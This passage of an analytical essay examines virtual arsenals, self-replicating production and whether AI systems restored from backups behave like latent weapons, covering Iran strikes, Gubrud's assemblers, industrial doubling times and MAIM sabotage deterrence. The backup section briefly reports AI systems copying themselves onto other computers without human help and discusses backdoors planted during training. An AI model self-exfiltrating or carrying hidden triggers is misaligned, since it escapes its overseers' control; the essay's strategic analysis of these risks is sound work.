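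Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

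The attacks delayed an Iranian bomb, but the attackers do not know by how long. A cautious estimate is that Iran would need several months to build its first bomb if it has kept the uranium, some centrifuges and enough specialists, and several years if it has lost them.

#### What the attacks say about latency

It is hard to argue that latency protected Iran. Fuhrmann had thought that working enrichment plants might deter an attack, partly because the sites would be dispersed and partly because bombing them could spread radioactive material. Iran had dispersed plants and a site deep under a mountain. Fear of contamination may have protected the operating reactor at Bushehr, which has remained undamaged, but it did not protect the enrichment plants.

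His condition about restraint fits the case better. In March 2025 American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel's government said it had to act before Iran could. This is the uncertainty in Bas and Coe's second model. The case also exposes a weakness in Fuhrmann's theory, because after any attack one can say that the attacker must have doubted the victim's restraint. The theory would be more useful if it could identify beforehand how much doubt would lead to an attack.

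Nuclear fears were not the only cause. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened its allies in 2024, which reduced the losses an attacker could expect. In the earlier arithmetic, reducing those losses from 50 to 10 makes even a two-year delay worth fighting for.

The attacks also haven't made Iran more willing to make concessions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports a July assessment that further strikes would probably not soften Iran's demands. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that Iran's representative at the IAEA argued in November that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. Whatever Iran is hiding, Mazarr's dilemma between inspection and survival gives it a clear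 military reason to keep inspectors away.

### How far these cases resemble a disarmed world

Fuhrmann thinks the record gives some reason to believe that nuclear powers could still deter one another after disarming. An important exception he makes is a quick invasion, where latency would probably help only a country that was days from a bomb. Countries that fear losing a war in a month would therefore want very short lead times, which leave rivals the least warning.

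The cases also come from a world in which other countries have nuclear weapons. The United States could attack Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation. In a disarmed world, an attacker's own plants for rebuilding weapons might be attacked in return, which could make such attacks rarer between equals. But Japan would no longer be protected by the American arsenal, and might find latency much less reassuring on its own.

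Countries would also find it harder to show restraint under Schell's treaty. Today, a country able to build nuclear weapons can reassure its neighbours by not designing warheads or making their parts. The treaty would permit the kind of preparations that now make a country look as if it is racing to build weapons, so governments would have to rely on the treaty and its inspectors to distinguish permitted preparations from the start of a breakout.

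Bas and Coe find that when neither side has the new weapon yet, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it first, or if both expect a war once one of them gets it. Two equally capable rivals would thus have less reason to fight beforehand, as long as neither expected the other to attack after getting the weapon first.

Their historical example is not encouraging on that last point. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes in New Zealand, reaching some before others. In the first of the Musket Wars, tribes that had newly acquired guns tried to destroy or enslave those that had none. Bas and Coe argue that they attacked preventively, before their rivals could get muskets too. The tribes had no inspectors or treaty, and a musket is far easier to use than a nuclear weapon. But no tribe had started with guns, and several that got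 them first used their monopoly to attack.

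## What changes when the means of production copies itself?

A warhead plant makes warheads but not more warhead plants, so a country that starts late stays a fixed number of weapons behind. If each factory can build another, one factory becomes two, then four, then eight, and the gap in numbers grows with each doubling.

### Gubrud's argument

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, considered what this would mean for war in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He was mainly concerned with assemblers, hypothetical machines about the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005) explains that an assembler would follow a program, take building blocks from its surroundings and put each one in its intended place, much as a living cell builds proteins. With the right program, it could also build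 a copy of itself. The copies would keep copying themselves until there were enough of them, and only then start making the desired product.

Gubrud thought that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours, a country that already had the facilities could have as many assemblers as its materials and energy allowed. The assemblers would build more specialised machines, which would build the weapons. The whole process might take only a day. He expected early versions to be slower and to need vats of fluid, special ingredients and more energy.

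In such a race, each generation of assemblers that a country lost by starting late would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's. Gubrud thought a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. No government could safely wait once a hostile rival had begun, so each would have a strong reason to begin first.

Countries would therefore find it hard to keep their standing forces small. A country with assemblers could multiply its forces at very little cost, and holding back would leave an enormous gap between the forces it had and the forces it could have. A virtual arsenal is a gap of this kind that governments keep open on purpose. Gubrud doubted that the gap created by assemblers would last long. He thought peace at low levels of armament might be impossible to maintain without very strong arms control and highly intrusive inspection.

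He also considered it unrealistic to expect rivals to be equal. One side would have assemblers that copied themselves faster, or more territory and resources. A country that knew it was weaker might start building early and in secret, then feel pressure to use its lead before losing it. An established power might attack a newcomer that was growing quickly.

Gubrud expected the danger to persist after both sides had built huge forces, because those forces would be in close contact. He expected assemblers to fill the sea with so many tiny sensors that nothing as large as a Trident submarine could hide there. Both sides would also fill it with small weapons, each within easy reach of an enemy. One side could secretly order all its weapons to fire at the same instant. Even if the victim's weapons were programmed to fire back automatically, a warning could not reach them faster than the speed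 of light. The more weapons there were, the closer together they would be, and the less time the victim would have. He thought the problem would be even worse in orbit, where weapons are faster, and somewhat less extreme along land borders, where missiles must still travel some distance to reach a country's strongholds.

Gubrud was unsure whether nuclear weapons would restrain the two sides. Assemblers could dig shelters for an entire population and build interceptors in almost any number, which might convince a government that it could survive a limited nuclear attack. A country falling behind might then build many more nuclear weapons.

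Gubrud's argument doesn't depend on assemblers. He pointed out that relying on people has always limited the scale of military production, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. If AI could replace them everywhere, from the mine to the battlefield, a government could expand its forces simply by ordering it. He called a fully automated production system "by definition potentially self-replicating", although ordinary factories would take much longer than assemblers to copy themselves.

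As a remedy, he proposed limiting stocks of weapons and the facilities for mass-producing them. Treaty partners would keep monitoring equipment on each other's territory, which could assure them that nobody was preparing a large build-up. He wanted governments to set this up in peacetime, because even a threat of force could make them abandon a weak agreement. Ultimately he saw no solution except a single international security system, created by agreement among countries.

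### Why a head start lasts

The figures in the following cases are invented, except for the fifteen-minute doubling time, which comes from Gubrud. Suppose that two forces, A and B, start at the same size and have the same doubling time, T, but A starts growing first. If the head start is d, A has already doubled d/T times when B begins. Both then grow at the same rate, so A remains 2^(d/T) times as large as B. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a one-hour head start gives A four doublings, or a ratio of 16 to 1.

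In the earlier case of two sides slowly rebuilding their nuclear arsenals, A's proportional lead faded within a year, but a self-replicating force keeps its proportional lead until it runs out of resources. In the table, each side starts with one unit and has enough material for about a million.

| Time since A started | A's force | B's force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
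| 2 hours | 256 | 16 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 hours | About 1 million | About 66,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 5½ hours | About 1 million | About 262,000 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 hours | About 1 million | About 1 million | Equal |

A reaches its limit at hour 5. This lets B, which started an hour later, catch up by hour 6 if it survives that long. But the limit also gives A a deadline, because its lead in numbers is greatest at hour 5 and gone by hour 6. A race to rebuild nuclear weapons is probably most dangerous at the beginning, but here A has the most to gain by attacking near the end.

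B can catch up only if it has its own supply of materials. If both sides mined the same stretch of seabed, A would have about 94 per cent of the minerals by the time they ran out. Gubrud expected rivals to compete for the oceans and space, and wanted governments to settle who owned these resources before anyone could exploit them. Separate supplies may also be unequal. If A's territory could support twice as large a force as B's, A would end up with a lead of two to one even if it started last.

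In a long race, a difference in doubling times matters more than a head start. Suppose A starts a year before B but doubles every twelve months, while B doubles every ten. B catches up six years after A began, when both forces have grown 64-fold, and its lead then keeps growing. If they had started together, B would have had twice A's force after five years and four times as much after ten.

A slow self-replicating force may be safer in one respect than a virtual nuclear arsenal, because the advantage from a head start depends on its length relative to the doubling time. If forces double once a year, a month's head start makes A's force only about 6 per cent larger than B's. In a nuclear race, the same month could give A a monopoly.

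A hidden stock has the same effect as a head start. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 self-replicating machines, and inspectors miss another 3,000 that side A has hidden. Side A then starts two doublings ahead, and its four-to-one advantage could last for the whole race.

### Growing back after an attack

Suppose an attack destroys all but one in a thousand of the machines in a self-replicating force. The survivors need about ten doublings to restore it, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. That would take two and a half hours with a doubling time of fifteen minutes, and five years with a doubling time of six months. Machines that cannot copy themselves would never restore the force without outside help.

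The same calculation shows how much warning a limit on stocks might give. If a treaty cut both sides' forces to a thousandth of their former size, a violator would need five years to rearm fully in the slow case, but less than an afternoon in the fast one. Gubrud was right to want limits on facilities too, because a country would need more time if it had to build special vats before its assemblers could start.

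The ability to regrow looks useful for a second-strike force. A single assembler could restart production if it carried everything it needed to copy itself, so an attacker would have to destroy every one. An automated industry would be more fragile, because a robot factory needs steel, chips, electricity and much else that other factories make. If one in a thousand factories survived, the industry could regrow only if the survivors included every essential kind. An attacker might prevent regrowth by destroying all the chip plants, even if most of the other factories were left standing.

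Regrowth restores a force's size but may not restore its relative strength. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 units, and A destroys all but one of B's without losing any of its own.

| | A's force | B's force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the attack | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Ten doublings later, if A has also been growing | About 1 million | About 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Ten doublings later, if A was already at its limit | 1,000 | About 1,000 | About equal |

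If A has also been growing, B is back to its old size but proportionally just as far behind. It recovers its relative strength only if A has run out of room to grow. A can also prevent B from recovering by continuing to attack. If A destroys more than half of B's force in each doubling time, B shrinks. A would have half a year to find half of B's remaining factories if they doubled every six months, but finding half the survivors every fifteen minutes, if that were the doubling time, would be very difficult if they were tiny and scattered.

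A thousand-to-one disadvantage matters less for retaliation than for winning a contest. B needs a force of comparable size to defeat A's forces or hold territory against them, but it can retaliate with just enough weapons to do damage that A would find unacceptable. If that takes 200 units, a single surviving unit can produce them in eight doublings, whether A has a thousand units or a million.

This works as long as the amount of force that B needs stays fixed. Suppose that one in every thousand of A's units is an interceptor that can stop one of B's weapons. After eight doublings, B has 256 units, while A has 256,000, of which 256 are interceptors, enough to stop everything B has. Waiting does not help B, because the interceptors double as fast as its weapons. Gubrud's mass-produced shelters and interceptors could have this effect, and retaliation would then depend on relative strength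 too.

### Other warnings and the doubts about assemblers

Mike Treder, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology think tank, also thought that nuclear deterrence might not survive this technology. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) argues that trade would also restrain governments less, because a country that could make everything from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Other countries can track a nuclear programme because it needs a large industry. They would find it much harder to predict the strength of a neighbour that could approve a new weapon and produce vast numbers of it "overnight". Treder acknowledged that this uncertainty might make governments more cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike first.

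Secrecy would be particularly dangerous if doubling times were very short. If the doubling time were fifteen minutes, a government that took a day to decide would give its rival time for 96 doublings, and the rival would run out of materials long before then.

In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix similarly warn of a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war. They add that the risks depend heavily on how long the technology takes to develop, which nobody knows.

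Altmann, a German physicist, treated assemblers as a visionary concept and concentrated on military uses of nanotechnology that seemed closer, though he expected most to be at least ten years away. He feared arms races over all of them and thought armed autonomous systems were especially likely to reduce stability. Several of his proposed limits would have prevented the crowded battlefields that worried Gubrud. He wanted to ban sensors smaller than a few centimetres, nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, and weapons in space. He also proposed banning armed autonomous systems or, failing that, requiring a human to decide when they fired. He thought, much as Gubrud had, that governments would in the long term need very intense inspection rights and criminal law at the international level.

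Nobody has built an assembler. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found no consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible and noted that academics gave it little explicit attention. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites the researcher Ben Snodin, who guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 but emphasised that his guess was unstable. The article adds that automating scientific research could make it arrive considerably sooner.

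Another doubt is whether useful assemblers would have to copy themselves. People have worried that tiny machines might escape and consume the natural world. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that manufacturers could avoid this by using fixed nanofactories, whose fabricators would stop working if removed. They quote Eric Drexler, who had warned of runaway assemblers in 1986 but by 2004 thought military competition was the greater concern, because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Fixed nanofactories are a good answer to fears of an accident but not to Gubrud's argument, because they could still contribute to exponential growth. *Molecular Manufacturing* describes a nanofactory that could build duplicates of itself, and lists an "unstable arms race" among its risks.

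### How fast could ordinary industry double?

Industry can make its own machines but not its own workers. There are several recent estimates of how fast it could grow if AI and robots did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war.

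Binder calculates that this whole network of industries could reproduce itself in about a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. He assumes that machines can replace all the workers, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that the owners reinvest everything. If they reinvest only half, output doubles every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels at current costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. But even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would have little effect, because they make up a small part of the economy.

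Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy produces too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. A military race would encourage governments to reinvest more, but by the same estimate, reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would bring little benefit, because the industries that make machinery could not expand any faster. A country with a large machine-tool industry would therefore have a considerable advantage over one that started automating at the same time but whose economy was mostly offices and shops.

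Better technology could speed this up, but energy sets a limit. If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they replace that energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that with thin, cheap panels that last only a year, energy production could double in ten days to a month. Nanotechnology that did all its work locally, without long power lines, might reduce the doubling time to several days.

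That is still hundreds of times longer than Gubrud's fifteen minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since assemblers might grow much faster for a few hours on energy that a country had already stored. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a bacterium with a reported doubling time of less than ten minutes, but it needs a supply of food. The fastest microalgae live on sunlight and double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or send it anywhere. Gubrud's figure is therefore more plausible for a short burst than for the growth of an entire industry.

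*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that the number of robots could double within months even if their owners bought new ones only with what the existing ones earned. An interview by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses the case for doubling times of about a week. The interview, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that can copy themselves, and finally uses atomically precise manufacturing.

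### What robot makers can do now

Current production is a useful check on these estimates. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling their output every six months. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so this growth may not last. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, but output of arms was doubling only about every eight years.

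Denain and Rivière compared this with earlier surges in demand. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold afterwards. They concluded that a similar shock could reduce the doubling time for mature types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Existing supplies of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year until manufacturers made more gears.

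These estimates assume that people run the factories. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) also distinguishes ordinary manufacturing growth from growth in which robots make more robots. It calculates that the number of androids would have to rise by 73.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 15 months, to equal the number of humans by 2050. Human workers could in principle achieve that rate.

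The distinction matters after an attack. A human-run robot industry might double as quickly as a self-replicating one in peacetime, but a few surviving robots could not rebuild it. If the attack killed or scattered its engineers, the industry would recover more like a nuclear weapons complex that had lost its specialists.

### Objections to a rapid take-off

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder's calculation starts after AI has learned to do all the work.

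*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* is more sceptical about that first step. In its worked example, machines can do a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92. The gap is long because the example assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. If the supply doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to about 23. Binder, by contrast, expects machines to take over physical work soon after cognitive work, because an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

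Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* doubted that manufacturers could double their output of advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, though he had not studied chips in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all the goods. Consumers might well have enough cars after a few doublings, but in an arms race governments would keep buying weapons as long as their rivals did.

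It is also uncertain whether a country could keep its lead. By Binder's estimate, a two-year head start would give it four times its rival's production. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the possibility that growth would keep accelerating, so that the leading country eventually outgrew everyone else combined. Suppose country B always follows two years behind country A. A produces four times as much as B while output doubles every year, but 16 times as much if A's output has doubled every six months for the past two years.

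Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors as other countries copied the technology and further improvements brought smaller returns, according to an article about Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The report examines whether an early lead in AI might compound instead. Forethought's interview adds that authoritarian countries might lose the race to develop advanced AI but win the race to build factories. Waiting two years for building permits would make a two-year lead in AI much less valuable.

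### Growing first or arming first

The estimates imply very different kinds of race. In the table, both sides have the same doubling time and neither has reached its limit.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Head start that gives a 4-to-1 lead | Time to regrow from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud's assemblers | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 10 days | Fast end of the energy estimates in Part 4 | 20 days | 100 days |
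| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 2 years | 10 years |

If self-replicating factories doubled in number every year, governments would have time to notice a rival's build-up and negotiate. But they would also have to choose between making weapons and making more factories, which could recreate the problem of a virtual arsenal.

Suppose A and B start with equal, fully automated industries. A reinvests everything and doubles its output every year. B spends half its output on weapons and reinvests the other half, so by Binder's estimate its output doubles every 20 months. After three years, A can produce more than twice as much as B but has no weapons, while B has made weapons worth about three years of its original output. If both then switch entirely to weapons, A needs about eight months to catch up.

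B therefore has a reason to attack during those eight months, or earlier, before A's larger industry can produce weapons. A could avoid this by arming sooner, but it would then grow more slowly and might fall behind a third country that waited. A's factories would deter B only if enough of them could survive an attack to produce weapons afterward, much as Schell's treaty required for warhead plants.

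## Do AI systems restored from backups behave like virtual arsenals?

Even a fully automated industry might take a year to double, but copying an AI system takes about as long as copying a large file. In published tests, some AI systems have copied themselves onto other computers without human help. A government that used AI to plan operations, attack computer networks or steer drones could keep backups and expect to restore the whole force after an attack, much as Mazarr expected governments to reassemble their warheads.

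### What has to survive

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until computers run it. To bring a software force back, its owners need five things:

- A stored copy of the model that nobody has damaged or altered.
- Processors, the specialised chips that run the model, in a working data centre.
- Electricity for the processors and their cooling.
- Access keys, which unlock the stored copy and let the restored system log in to other systems.
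- Links to whatever the force acts through, such as drones, laboratories or an enemy's networks.

All of these are needed, like the steps for putting Ford's submarine back to sea, so an attacker can target whichever is most vulnerable. But some are far cheaper to duplicate than others. A second copy of the model costs little more than the disks that hold it, while a second data centre can cost billions of dollars.

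| | Virtual nuclear arsenal | AI system restored from a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Days or weeks with stored warheads, probably years with an idle industry | Minutes or hours, if enough processors still work |
| Survival | A few stores, factories and ports | Copies can be anywhere, but large data centres are few |
| Decay | Specialists retire and materials run out | The model forgets nothing, but everything around it changes |
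| Concealment | Warheads are easy to hide, factories are hard | Copies are very easy to hide, large data centres are hard |
| Theft | The thief gains a weapon and the owner loses one | The thief gains the whole system and the owner may not notice |

The biggest difference is that AI models don't decay in storage. A copy that has sat in a vault for ten years will be as capable as on the day its owners stored it, and nobody will have to relearn how to make it the way engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

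By the time an AI system is restored from a backup, its passwords may have expired, the drones may have new control software, and its rivals will probably have better models. Its owners can find most of these problems by restoring a few practice copies on ordinary rented computers and deleting them the same day. This would not cause the alarm that a drill at a warhead plant might.

### The hardware ceiling

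The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a force has 100,000 processors and each running copy of the model needs eight, so 12,500 copies can run at once. An attack stops every copy and destroys 60 per cent of the processors. The remaining 40,000 can run 5,000 copies, however many backups exist.

| Processors left | Backups left | Copies that can run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 12,500 |
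| 40,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | None | None |

One surviving backup is as good as ten. The other nine are useful only because they make it more likely that one survives.

Recovery up to this ceiling is very fast. If each running copy could start another every ten minutes, a single backup would grow to 5,000 copies in a little over two hours, doubling as self-replicating factories do. After that, the force can grow only as fast as its owners obtain more processors. At 5,000 a month, they would need a year to replace the 60,000 they had lost, and at 1,000 a month, five years.

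The fast phase resembles Mazarr's version of a virtual arsenal, in which governments keep the finished parts and only have to assemble them. The slow phase is closer to rebuilding from factories, which may belong to a supplier in another country. A software force can copy itself only while it has unused processors to run on, because the processors do not replicate.

Owners could get around the ceiling for a while. With a smaller model that needed only two processors per copy, they could run 20,000 copies on the same 40,000 processors, though each copy would be less capable. They could also take over processors from civilian work. If the country had another 500,000 in commercial data centres, it could replace its losses within days by taking some of them from businesses. Civilian data centres would then provide an incidental capacity to rebuild, as a civil nuclear industry does for weapons.

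### Bombed data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drone strikes on data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates tested commercial backups in March 2026. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes damage to buildings and power supplies, and further damage from the water used to fight the fires. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

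Six months later, AWS reported that most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) also reports that customers had to move their work elsewhere. But AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS was still replacing the equipment.

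A cloud company divides each region into zones so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this protection is limited when an attack destroys several sites in the same region. An enemy with enough drones could hit more than one zone, so protecting a model from a war probably requires a backup in another country, although one in the next town may protect it from a fire.

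The strikes fit the two phases well. Customers with distant backups recovered because AWS had working processors elsewhere, while the damaged sites were still out of use after half a year. Money was probably not the main obstacle to rebuilding, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, although a continuing war would slow any builder. But Iran hit only a small part of Amazon's network. An attack on most of a country's data centres would leave far fewer places to restore its backups, especially if spare capacity was already limited. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

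According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are considering putting data centres underground. Drell and Jeanloz suggested the same protection for a nuclear rebuilding capacity. Underground data centres would still need large connections to the surface for electricity and cooling, which an attacker could try to cut.

### Shared flaws and stolen copies

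Identical copies have identical weaknesses. If a force runs 12,500 copies of one model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy knows of a flaw that lets it disable that model, there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy can disable the whole force. Splitting the force evenly among five models, each with the same risk but unrelated flaws, reduces that chance to one in 100,000, but the owners then have to maintain five models.

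Restoring a force from a backup also restores the flaw an attacker used to disable it. The attacker can disable the force again as soon as the copies are running, unless the owners find and fix the flaw first. That could take much longer than the two hours needed to fill the processors with copies.

A backdoor, or hidden instruction, would be worse. It might let a model behave normally until it received a certain signal. If an enemy planted one during training, every later backup would contain it, and the owners might not know how far back to go for a clean copy. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney suggests that China could plant backdoors in American models or claim that it had. Either might keep the United States from trusting those models with military work. A false claim takes almost no effort to make, and its victim could spend months looking for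 a backdoor that doesn't exist.

Each backup also gives spies another copy to steal. Suppose each storage site has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and a 2 per cent chance each year of having its copy stolen, independently of the other sites.

| Backup sites | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% |
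| 10 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 33% |

Going from ten sites to twenty adds almost nothing to the chance of survival but nearly doubles the risk of theft. The owners could encrypt the copies and keep the key somewhere else, so that a thief would have to steal both. But the owners would also need both after an attack, and if they lost their only key they would lose every backup. Encrypting the backups also wouldn't stop a thief from taking the model from a data centre where it is running.

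A thief who copies an AI model gets everything its owner spent years developing, whereas stealing one warhead from an arsenal of fifty yields only that warhead. The thief's hardware still limits how many copies can run. With 30,000 processors, the thief could run 3,750 copies, compared with the owner's 12,500.

Theft could even make an attack less likely, because a country that can steal its rival's model has less reason to bomb the data centre. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give theft as one reason to doubt that an American lead would last, since China could probably steal the best American models if it wanted to. A comment under the article, defending the sabotage proposal that the article criticises, describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

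### Deterrence by sabotage

That proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI executive). They expected major powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and use it to dominate everyone else. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no government would try to race ahead. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

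MAIM's defenders acknowledge that its resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a threat to strike before a project succeeds and compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such a strike is much closer to the attack on a rival's plants that Schelling feared in a race to rebuild, although MAIM relies on the threat of attack to keep the peace.

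MAIM also differs from Schell's treaty because it works only while AI projects remain easy to disrupt, whereas the treaty needed the means of rebuilding to survive an attack. MAIM's supporters want governments to avoid protecting these projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Good backups would therefore weaken MAIM, though they would help Schell's kind of deterrence.

### How soon could a sabotaged project resume?

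Developers save their work at intervals while training a model. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI, argues that developers could return to the last good version after sabotage, even if they noticed the damage late. Attacks on hardware might not achieve much more. The essay's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI processors may differ in make, location and owner, and operators could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power.

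A rough calculation shows how much the type of attack matters. Suppose a training run has four months left, its speed is proportional to the number of processors, and no replacements arrive.

| What the attack does | Delay |
|---|---|
| Corrupts the model, and the developers notice the next day | 1 day |
| Corrupts the model, and the developers notice after two months | 2 months |
| Destroys 11 per cent of the processors | About 2 weeks |
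| Destroys 60 per cent of the processors | 6 months |

Saved versions limit the damage in the first two cases, where the developers would otherwise have to start over, but they don't shorten the delay from lost processors.

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then cause such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as its proponents expect. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that the argument can fail at several points even if each step looks more likely than not.

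Hendrycks and Khoja think projects would recover slowly. The best data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for "months or years". In the hardware example, such a blockade would hold the force at 5,000 copies. Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reply that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites or spread it over many smaller ones.

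Both sides are plausible because they have different attacks in mind. A cyberattack on a training run might set its victim back a few days, while missiles followed by a blockade might set it back years. So the attacks governments are most willing to make are the easiest to recover from. In the AI war games that the MIRI essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace.

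Even a long delay might not deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique published by the RAND Corporation, and its third author, Michael Mazarr, also proposed virtual arsenals. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that stopping voluntarily would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the country loses its programme either way. Backups strengthen this objection because a country that carries on and is attacked may be able to restore its programme, while one that stops has certainly lost it.

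Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as letting thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, and force it to spend money on protection. A rival that protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They want sabotage to hold back a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. A series of six-month delays might achieve this more modest aim. But the victim would learn from each attack what to protect next, so later attacks would probably have to be more violent to cause the same delay.

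### Making attacks pointless instead

In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He proposes that each country promise not to attack the other's AI projects and make its own hard to destroy by hiding and dispersing parts of them, strengthening the buildings and keeping spares. He sees this as a counterpart to the second-strike forces that kept the peace during the Cold War.

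Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, similarly want the United States to be able to withstand attacks on its AI industry and counter any new weapons a rival develops with AI's help. They care less about who reaches AGI first than about avoiding a disaster on the way.

Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, a country that loses a few months to sabotage can catch up, and its rivals gain little by attacking. If progress is sudden, a few months could decide which country dominates, and a well-protected project would frighten rivals more than an exposed one. Hiding data centres would also make it harder to see what a rival was doing. This is Mazarr's old dilemma between verification and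 survivability, and his new proposal relies on better intelligence to manage it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a government that wanted to stop one could threaten it only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Backups have this effect because they make the mildest attacks nearly useless while leaving data centres as vulnerable to bombs as before.

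### What ransomware does to the argument

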